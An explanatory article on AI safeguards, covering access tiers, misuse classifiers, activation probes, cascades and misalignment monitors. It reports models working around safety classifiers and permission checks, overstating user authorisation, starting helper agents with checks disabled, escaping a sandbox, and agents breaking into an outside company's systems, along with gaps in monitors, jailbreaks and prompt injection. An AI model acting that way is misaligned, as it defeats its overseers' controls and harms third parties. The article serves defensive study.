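# Detection and intervention as safeguards for AI models alongside access controls

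## What are access controls, and what are detection and intervention?

Access controls are rules on who may use an AI model, which of its capabilities they get, and which outside systems the model may reach. Detection means using software or people to check a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning, internal states or actions for signs of danger. Intervention is the response when a check finds something, from stopping one answer to banning an account or withdrawing a model. Companies apply these safeguards mainly to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Such models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, and a model working on its own might do damage that nobody asked for.

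### Five kinds of safeguard

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, sorts safeguards into five kinds. The Forum is an industry non-profit whose members, according to its *Membership* page, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each member must help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The report mainly describes these firms' own practices. Its classification is a useful overview, and the Forum is fairly open about each method's weak points, but the report is not independent evidence that the methods work.

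Limiting capability means keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Developers filter it from the training data, or try to make a finished model unlearn it. Vaccine design and weapon design draw on the same biology, so thorough filtering would ruin the model for legitimate science. A model can also infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains, and a user can supply it in the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers currently rely more on safeguards they apply after release.

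Behavioural training, which the Forum calls "behavioral alignment", shapes what a model does with its knowledge. The developer trains the model on examples of good refusals, or rewards it for answers that people or other models rate highly, to teach it to decline harmful requests and keep to its task when it works alone. The Forum concedes that this changes surface behaviour without removing the underlying capability, and that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

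Access controls set the conditions for using a model, while detection and intervention apply during that use. Detectors can examine a user's question, the model's answer, the earlier conversation, the account's past use, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering or acting) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes).

The fifth kind is support for outside defenders. The developer gives information and tools to governments, companies and researchers who can blunt an attack, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or finding flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure.

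The classification dates from June 2025, which is old for this field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list includes later briefs on monitoring chains of thought (January 2026) and on security for AI agents (June 2026). Still, the safeguards that OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, fit the five headings fairly well.

### Limits on users and limits on the model

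Access control covers two rather different activities. One is deciding which people get what. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives security professionals wider use of its models, is a current example. On its help page, as of November 2026, OpenAI describes three levels:

- Standard use comes with the ordinary safeguards and no access to models specialised for cybersecurity.
- Daybreak Blue makes several general models refuse less often, for verified defensive work such as analysing malware or checking patches.
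- Daybreak Red adds the specialised models, for authorised work that includes developing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw). OpenAI normally grants it only to organisations.

An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, and OpenAI may still turn them down. Approval takes effect only when someone turns on Daybreak for the work in question. Only Red customers get fewer refusals from Astra, the strongest model in cybersecurity when OpenAI launched it.

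Developers also limit who can use a model by releasing it in stages. A small group gets the model first, under close observation, and the developer gives more people access as the safeguards prove effective. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a plan, with a small group of testers doing advanced security work before wider access for defenders.

The other activity is deciding what the model itself may access. A sandbox is a closed computing environment with little or no network access and a restricted set of files. Permissions are narrower rules, applied inside or alongside a sandbox, such as which databases the model may query or how long it may work alone. A developer can also require a person to approve a command the model proposes before it runs. The Forum argues that these restrictions limit the damage when every other safeguard has failed, which is true as long as the model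 stays confined to the sandbox.

### One request, from sign-in to review

Suppose a security engineer has Daybreak Blue. She asks Astra to find out whether a flaw in her company's web server is exploitable, and then to fix it. Astra works here as an agent, meaning it uses tools and takes many steps by itself. The sequence in this example combines OpenAI's published descriptions with the Forum's general ones. Not every product has every step, and OpenAI withholds details that would help attackers.

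The account check comes first and determines which model she gets and how readily that model will refuse. It uses only her identity, approvals, sign-in key, Daybreak setting, and any sign that the account is risky, so the content of her request doesn't affect the result. Since she has Blue and not Red, Astra keeps its standard safeguards. She might do better with GPT-6 Sol, where Blue does reduce refusals.

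Next, an input check determines whether her message should reach the model. A model called a classifier scores the message, and perhaps the conversation before it, for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer can block a message with a high score or mark it for a closer look. The classifier can't directly verify who owns the web server, and an intruder could send the same words.

If the message passes, Astra may still refuse. It learns when to refuse in training, and it decides based on the instructions, the conversation and the files it has opened. A user can try to defeat this with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field. Users jailbroke early models quickly. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, recalls that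 users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety work. Astra resists jailbreaks much better, though not perfectly. OpenAI reports that it refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures measure only the model's own refusals. For biology, at least, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers, hoping that a prompt that gets past one will not automatically get past the other.

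While Astra writes, further checks can run on the answer as it appears. A classifier can score the text, and a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, can detect problems that are not visible in the text. These checks are used to decide whether to let the answer continue. They provide better evidence than the input check because there is now an answer to examine.

With an agent, there are also actions to examine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that inspects the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is doing more than it is allowed to. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor runs asynchronously alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor stops the conversation, and stopping does not reverse it. Coverage also depends on how the engineer's company connects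 to the model. Through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, the monitor can halt the work if the requests preserve the conversation in certain ways; otherwise it can only send alerts. Through another interface, this monitor does not run at all, though other safety checks do. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, when the monitor pauses a chat, the user may be able to read the findings and decide whether to continue.

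The last check happens after the model answers, sometimes long after. Software or staff review the account's activity for patterns that no single message reveals, then decide whether to leave the account alone, send a warning, reduce its access or ban it. The result feeds back into the start of the sequence. OpenAI sets Astra to refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and lets its monitors consider more context for those accounts. Detection has then changed the terms of access, and trained behaviour carries out the change. Since one safeguard can serve several of the Forum's categories, they are best taken as names for functions.

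### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI model. For example, OpenAI plans against someone using Astra to develop a self-spreading attack on widely used software. Misalignment is when a model pursues goals or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of skill at developing exploits, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Both examples involve break-ins, but safeguards have to detect them in different places.

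Identity checks help considerably against misuse but very little against misalignment. Even if our engineer is who she claims to be and has every approval, her agent can still enter a system she never mentioned. In internal testing, the user may be one of the developer's own researchers. Sandboxes and permissions matter more against misalignment because they restrict the agent regardless of what its user intended. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened the isolation and network controls around it, among other things.

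Input checks can also miss misalignment. A classifier can look for a harmful request from a malicious user, but an agent that oversteps may have started from an innocent one. Training against misuse teaches the model to refuse the user, while training against misalignment has to teach it to respect restrictions and stay within its assigned scope, even when a forbidden shortcut would finish the job. OpenAI calls this kind of alignment its primary lever and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

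Checks for misuse compare the model's answer or action with a policy on what it may provide to this kind of user, while checks for misalignment compare what the agent is doing with what the user asked for. Deleting a database is fine if the user asked for it and disastrous otherwise, so a detector that has access only to the command cannot distinguish the two cases. A malicious user evades detection by rewording prompts or splitting the work over several accounts, whereas a misaligned model might write reasoning that looks harmless.

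The remedy after review depends on whether the user or the model was at fault. Banning a malicious user removes a source of harm. If the engineer's agent overstepped, banning her would not help, and the developer has to correct, restrict or withdraw the model. OpenAI accordingly warns that a flag from its misalignment monitor is not proof that the user broke a rule, or even that the agent disobeyed.

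Some cases have features of both misuse and misalignment. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. This is misuse because a person intends the harm. But the user is innocent, and the agent visibly departs from its task, so a monitor built for misalignment may be what detects the attack.

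### How often a detector is right

Four rates describe a detector's performance, and they are easy to confuse. In this invented example, a service handles a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and a detector sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

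Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the detector catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, here 90 of 10,089, or less than 1%. A reviewer would go through about 111 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Precision is this low, despite high recall and a low false positive rate, because dangerous requests are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false flags than true ones. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly, here about 1%.

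If a developer raises the score required for the detector to flag something, false alarms fall, but the detector usually misses some dangerous cases too. The Frontier Model Forum describes this trade-off between recall and precision as inherent to detection, and lists needless refusals and slower answers among the drawbacks of aiming for high recall.

The four rates also differ in how easy they are to measure. A developer can measure the flag rate directly from live traffic and estimate precision by having people review a sample of the flagged requests. Recall is harder to estimate because the ten dangerous requests in the "not flagged" column look the same to the developer as the other 989,901.

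## Why do developers not rely on access controls alone?

Developers vet people mostly for access to special versions of a model. Almost anyone can open an ordinary account, so most traffic comes from users who have hardly been vetted. Developers therefore still have reason to monitor use after granting access, even with a detector as imprecise as the one in that example.

The Frontier Model Forum gives a different reason. Ideally a model would decline to do harm, but the Forum argues that research on how to train such a model is young and its effect is uncertain, so developers may add detection and access controls. The field also lacks a reliable way to measure how well the training has worked. This is a good argument for having safeguards besides training, but it doesn't explain why a developer with strict access controls would also need detection, since the Forum offers both as remedies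 for the same weakness. The need for detection depends on what can still go wrong after a developer has approved someone for access.

### Access tiers in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to everyone, and its classifiers block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Passing the vetting therefore changes what the classifiers block but not the underlying model. Anthropic also runs Claude Security on Mythos 5.1, which scans a company's code and suggests patches for a person to review. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security without getting direct access to Mythos.

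Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI at first. In April 2026, it was giving Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI was trying to reach many more defenders through identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Their approaches have since become more similar. In October, Anthropic merged its separate schemes into a larger one with three tiers, announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access is for work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Hospitals, small security firms, maintainers of open-source software and individual researchers with a record of finding vulnerabilities can qualify for it, according to Nex Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the announcement. Red Team Access is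 open only to organisations and adds penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points. Its users are still blocked from actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and the strictest requirements.

OpenAI has kept the loosest settings on its strongest models for a small group. By late November, it had extended GPT-6 Astra's reduced refusals beyond Daybreak Red, but only to Daybreak Blue users whose organisation also holds Red approval. Reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in mid-November, require Red itself. OpenAI rates both models as critical in cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale, and tightened their default limits. It concedes that the tighter limits hamper some legitimate research and that the new models are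 less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI introduced on 5 November, needs a separate approval on top of Red.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, keeping its two-name arrangement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks can't confirm that by itself, because a classifier would block less whether it had become more precise or merely more lenient.

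Developers also have a commercial reason to use detection. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says it can offer Fable to all users because of its strong safeguards. Without the classifiers, Anthropic would presumably have to vet Fable users the same way it vets Mythos users.

### What vetting can miss

A security team looking for vulnerabilities in its own server needs much the same skills as an attacker looking for them in someone else's. Anthropic gives this overlap, known as dual use, as its reason for blocking most cybersecurity work in its general models. Vetting users doesn't remove the problem, because a developer who approves someone for defensive work can't give them only the defensive part of the skill.

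Even an ordinary biology question can have a harmful purpose. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The person could be an immunology student or someone assembling a dangerous answer from harmless-looking parts. Wybitul uses the example to argue for vetting users, and he has a point, because the user's identity is one of the few useful clues when the wording doesn't reveal the purpose. But identity doesn't prove purpose, and vetting reflects only what was known when the user was approved.

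People can change after they are verified, or turn out to have been dishonest all along. The evidence for this worry is indirect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted. An individual researcher might offer such payments as a record of finding vulnerabilities. The payouts are the attacker's own claim, and nothing suggests that this person applied to a verification programme. But if the claim is true, the attacker had an honest record alongside a criminal one, and a check on the honest record would have found nothing wrong.

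Some of the report's evidence favours the current arrangement of vetting and stricter classifiers. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the only misuse of either family in the report was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because Fable had been available for only about three months when the reporting period ended, and the report can cover only what Anthropic noticed.

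Stolen credentials are a better-documented problem. The same report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to leak it. In several break-ins, they stole a company's API keys for AI services from its software vendors. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to identify the account it is using. One attacker then used a stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a non-profit. Checking the account's owner would not have helped, because the account belonged to a genuine customer.

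Three weeks is also a poor result for detection. In another of these break-ins, the attackers took only about three hours to get from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems. The attacker with the stolen key was not using Mythos, so the case shows how ordinary account security can fail but provides little evidence about the verification programmes.

Developers can make this kind of theft harder. Defense Access customers must switch from API keys to a phishing-resistant login method by 15 December 2026, according to a Korean summary of the programme, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has approved. Either measure would probably have stopped someone who had only a stolen key. They would do less against an intruder who had taken over an approved engineer's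 computer, or against an engineer who misused their own access.

### Closer watching for trusted users

Loosening a model's refusals for vetted users adds to the need for detection, because those refusals would otherwise slow down a dishonest user or an intruder in an honest user's account. Anthropic also found in its own tests that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5, another of its models, to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests monitoring approved users in particular, for signs such as a login from an unexpected country or an odd pattern of requests.

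Both companies have made this a condition of access, at least in part. Anthropic requires everyone in its verification programme to let it retain their data. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, an agreement not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. Customers with such an agreement must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. In April, Botcrawl reported that OpenAI might limit its more permissive models where it can see little about the user, such as on other companies' platforms. GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, and OpenAI has added monitoring for misalignment, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays CyberScoop's reporting.

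The exception is people who handle classified or otherwise sensitive information, for whom the Forum thinks access controls without detailed monitoring might be more appropriate. A developer who agrees to this comes close to relying on access controls alone, and would have to compensate with much stricter vetting.

### What the model does after the user is approved

Vetting users does little about misalignment, even when the users are the developer's own staff. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with the permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a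 goal of its own.

That rate is low, but a service that produced ten million responses a month could have up to a thousand such cases. Sandboxes can also fail. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in one to read files outside it. People or automated systems have to watch the model's actions to detect that a restriction has stopped working.

### Why detection needs access control

Detection and intervention also depend on access controls. If a developer detects misuse and bans the account, but a new account is free, the person can return within minutes and has another chance to evade detection each time.

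A malicious user's chance of evading detection can rise quickly with the number of accounts they open. If a detector stops the user 90% of the time on each account, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* accounts gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 52% with seven accounts and 90% with 22. Real attempts are not independent, because the developer learns from each one and may link the accounts, while the attacker learns as well. Still, the value of a ban depends heavily on how hard it is to open another account. The Frontier Model Forum recommends strong identity checks partly to make it difficult for someone to open several accounts. Needing another physical security key makes this a little harder, and needing a second convincing identity makes it much harder.

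Vetting also makes a strict detector easier to justify. Fable's classifiers block a lot of legitimate work, which would be hard to defend if security professionals had no alternative. Refusals were already a grievance before the programmes grew; in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. With a separate route for approved defenders, a developer can be strict with everyone else and accept that some blocks will be mistakes.

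In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a post for GovAI, Anderljung and Hazell describe a misuse-use tradeoff: the earlier a safeguard acts, the more good uses it tends to prevent along with the bad ones. They therefore prefer to act late where possible, for instance by taking down harmful images or prosecuting the people who made them. They accept restrictions on what a model will do when the harm would be severe, when later measures are too weak alone, or when the developer can target the restriction narrowly. Their example of a narrow restriction requires both detection and access controls, because the developer monitors outputs to find users who keep producing inappropriate material and then reduces those users' access.

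### What two 90% safeguards add up to

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and vetting stops 900 of them. If detection then stops 90 of the remaining 100, ten people get through, or 1%. In general, if vetting stops a share *v* of people and detection stops a share *d* of those who pass, the share who get through is (1 − *v*) × (1 − *d*).

*d* applies only to people who pass vetting, and they are not a random sample of the 1,000. They may have a stolen identity, a real job in security, or more patience than the others, and their requests look like approved work because approved work includes finding ways into systems. In this invented example, if detection stops only half of them, 50 people get through, or 5%. That is five times as many as before, even though the vetting is the same and the detector's overall score may not have changed.

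| | Would fail vetting | Would pass vetting | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attempting misuse | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Detector stops | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Detector misses | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A developer who tested this detector on all 1,000 people would correctly find that it stops 90% of them. But that figure doesn't predict how well the detector works after vetting, when it faces only the people in the middle column. Detection alone lets 100 people through, and adding vetting reduces that to 50. This is a worthwhile improvement, but a developer who multiplied the two headline figures would have expected only ten to get through. The 50 who remain are probably also more capable than average, so they could account for more than their share of the harm.

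The dependence could instead help the developer. Approved users have told the developer what work to expect, and a small group is easier to watch closely. If detection stopped 95 of the 100 who pass, only 0.5% would get through. Scoring each safeguard separately cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing safeguards in combination as well as one by one. Here, testers would attempt misuse from accounts that have already passed the vetting.

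### Giving defenders a head start

Besides keeping people out, access tiers let developers give defenders stronger capabilities than attackers can get, or the same capabilities sooner. This approach, called differential access, is meant to let defenders fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

Some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret because the participants did their own counting and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were. It also has not published how many have been fixed, and finding a flaw does not make software safer until someone fixes it.

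An analyst at Booz Allen, a consulting firm in the pilot, used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems, with 138 collections of code between them, in 12 days. The firm says a review of this size used to take months and a larger team. This is also a participant's own report, but it suggests that the model can make reviews faster with fewer people. The benefit may be limited by the work that follows, because people who know the systems still have to confirm each flaw and approve the repair. Anthropic expects checking and repairing flaws to become the slow part, and advises organisations to set aside more staff for it. At the end of November, it opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's cloud service for government work.

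A head start is also temporary by nature, and much of the disagreement about access controls comes down to how temporary.

### The dispute over access control

Despite its title, Wybitul's paper proposes combining access controls with a classifier that sorts the model's output into risk categories, such as advanced virology. The system then checks whether the user holds the credentials required for that category. Everyday material needs no credentials, and the system refuses clearly harmful requests regardless of who makes them.

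For a first version he suggests only one restricted category, covering advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. A user would qualify with an organisation's email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. What happens next depends on how sure the classifier is:

- If it is confident that an unverified user is getting restricted material, the system refuses and explains which credentials are missing.
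- In borderline cases the answer continues, with extra logging and a review afterwards.
- Verified users get their answers without interruption, while the system keeps a log for audits.

Wybitul's proposal resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI were running a year later, so the basic idea has proved practical. But the paper contains no experiment, so it can't show that the idea is safe. Wybitul doesn't settle how to verify people or where to draw the categories, and he lists privacy, unequal access and mistaken blocks among the drawbacks. He also proposes building the classifier into the model with gradient routing, a training method that steers one kind of knowledge into its own small module, so that activity in the module reveals the topic. Gradient routing has shown promise in smaller models, but he acknowledges that it still needs testing in large ones. The main protection left in his design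 against a stolen account or a dishonest expert is the audit log, which helps only if someone reads it in time.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, arguing that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's restrictions, a restricted model can leak, and another group can build its equal. They conclude that attackers will have capable agents whatever any one company does. They want defenders to build attacking agents, study them in closed test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that only defend.

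If Zhuo and colleagues are right about the spread of capabilities, restricting a model does little more than delay access to them. That doesn't make detection a better choice than access control, because a developer who can't control who runs a copy of its model can't monitor that copy either. Zhuo and colleagues raise the same problem with filters on a model's output. They would still use access controls for the agents they want to build. They would release attack capabilities in tiers according to measured strength, confine the agents to isolated networks that log every action, and possibly reserve the deepest capabilities for authorised users.

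The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest. Wybitul discusses how a company should treat a request on its own servers, while Zhuo and colleagues discuss attackers who no longer need the company. The main question is how far restricted models stay ahead of the ones anyone can download, and neither paper measures this. Some security researchers already feel that the lead is too small to help them. They say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA relays.

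## How does a detector judge a single conversation?

When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can check every exchange as it happens. The check has to use little compute because nearly all exchanges are harmless, and it has to be fast because users are waiting. Developers mostly choose between a general language model instructed to look for harm, a language model trained only for that task, and a linear probe, though the newest systems combine them.

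### Instructing a language model to look for harm

The simplest detector is a prompted classifier. The developer writes an instruction, such as to say whether a text is harmful, and sends it with the conversation to a language model, whose reply is the verdict. This takes no training, and the developer can change what the detector looks for by editing the instruction.

The drawback of using a second model as a monitor is cost, because it has to process everything the first one does. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of a service if the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors. A smaller monitor is cheaper but can be much worse. In their tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the attacks placed in very long inputs, while the smaller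 Flash Lite missed 55%. The researchers also tried eight alternatives to their original prompt, but none both caught more attacks and flagged fewer harmless requests.

A prompted classifier also delays the answer if the developer holds it back until the classifier has finished. Like any detector that judges one conversation at a time, it can miss a harmful task that a user has split across several conversations, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

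### Training a classifier for the task

A trained classifier starts as an ordinary language model. The developer then fine-tunes it, or trains it further on labelled examples, until it can score how likely a text is to break the rules. Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard are examples.

Good examples of harmful requests are scarce because few people ask for help with weapons, so Anthropic has language models write them. Anthropic first writes a list of principles, called a constitution, that sets out what is allowed and what isn't. For instance, help with college chemistry homework is allowed, but help making the most tightly controlled chemicals isn't. A model then writes examples of both allowed and disallowed requests. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors for biological weapons on about 70,000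 such prompts, half of them harmful.

By one estimate, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A classifier can process the prompt in parallel with the main model, without delaying the first word of the answer. Checking the answer takes slightly longer, because the classifier can't score text until the main model has produced it.

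Trained classifiers take more time to develop than the alternatives, and they get worse as texts get longer. *LongGuard* (2026) tested six of them on unsafe passages surrounded by harmless filler. Recall fell steadily as the filler grew, whether it came from Wikipedia, real chats, code or Chinese text. Two fixes that need no retraining consistently improved recall, so part of the problem seems to be how these models process long texts.

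### Probing the model's own activations

A probe avoids running a second model at all. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it computes thousands of activations in every one of its layers. It needs these numbers anyway to write its answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

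p = sigmoid(W · activation + b)

W is the list of weights, b is the constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 with b = −1. The raw score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.82. The developer finds W and b by training on labelled conversations and leaves the main model unchanged.

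A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate the difference for a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe also adds negligible delay, because it can score a token as soon as the main model has processed it.

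A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so the Frontier Model Forum expects developers to retrain probes for each new version. Retraining may not always be necessary, however. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families and found that they stayed about as accurate on two later models built from the same base.

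A probe's flags are also hard to explain, because thousands of weights contribute to the score and few of them mean anything to a person. *GateWatch* (2026) proposes small logical circuits instead, partly for this reason and partly because a service may want to run so many probes at once that their compute adds up, even though each one uses little.

Probes can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. One remedy is to append a short instruction to the user's message, asking for a classification, and apply the probe to the activations from that instruction. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), earlier work by Tillman and Mossing showed that this improves monitoring on unfamiliar inputs. The developer can discard the instruction afterwards, so it doesn't affect the answer. The extra tokens require more computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put a similar probe at 3% of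 the main model's computation, against 0.1% for a plain one, though these figures are illustrative because the real ones are confidential.

### From many token scores to one decision

A probe produces a score at every token, and the developer has to turn these scores into a decision. Relying on the highest score can cause false alarms, because a single odd token can score high in a harmless text. For example, if four tokens have raw scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3, the highest score gives a probability of 0.99, while the average, −1, gives about 0.27. A dangerous passage should produce high scores over many tokens in a row, so averaging should lower its score only a little.

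Cunningham and colleagues average token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, and found that much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In live use, they keep a single running score and move it part of the way towards each new token's score. This has much the same effect but requires storing only one number.

Training is also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to give a score before the exchange is over. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraphs, and only one might later turn dangerous. If every token counted equally in training, the score for the shared opening would drift towards a probability of 0.5, because half the examples containing it are labelled harmful.

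The researchers therefore weight each token in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the token's averaged raw score and τ is a setting fixed at 1. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can give the harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty. A confident high score anywhere in a harmless exchange incurs a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one flag in live use stops the rest of the answer. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it most.

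### Judging the question and the answer together

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased compute use by 23.7%, and that one universal jailbreak defeated them in a public bounty programme.

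Further testing showed that the answer classifier could miss dangerous answers because it never received the question, and some answers look harmless without it. Attacks that exploited the old design also tended to make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. This loss of capability offers some protection, but the wide gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces the model's capability even less.

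Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens, each time using the whole conversation so far. The existing prompt classifier did this job well without special training. They also dropped the separate answer classifier to keep the system simple. The new arrangement still used about 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model was now checking the answers.

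### Escalating only the suspicious exchanges

A cascade reduces the compute needed. A lightweight detector screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive detector, which makes the decision. Many false alarms from the first detector are acceptable because its flags trigger a second check, not a refusal.

If the first stage uses c₁ units of compute per exchange, the second uses c₂, and a share f of traffic goes on to the second stage, the average compute per exchange is c₁ + f × c₂. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of that average. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange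 classifier, but much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, since the updated second stage alone used three times less.

Since most of the remaining cost lay in the first stage, the obvious next step was to replace it with a probe. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

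final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gave an exchange a raw score of 2 and the classifier gave it −4, the classifier's score would outweigh the probe's, and the final score would be 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, a probability of about 0.33.

The evidence for combining a probe with a text classifier comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teamers. A probe using all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the two together did substantially better than either alone. The probe and the classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes than two text classifiers were, probably because the activations contain signals that are hard to get from the text. However, recorded attacks can't adapt to a new detector, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers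 also chose the best mixing weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

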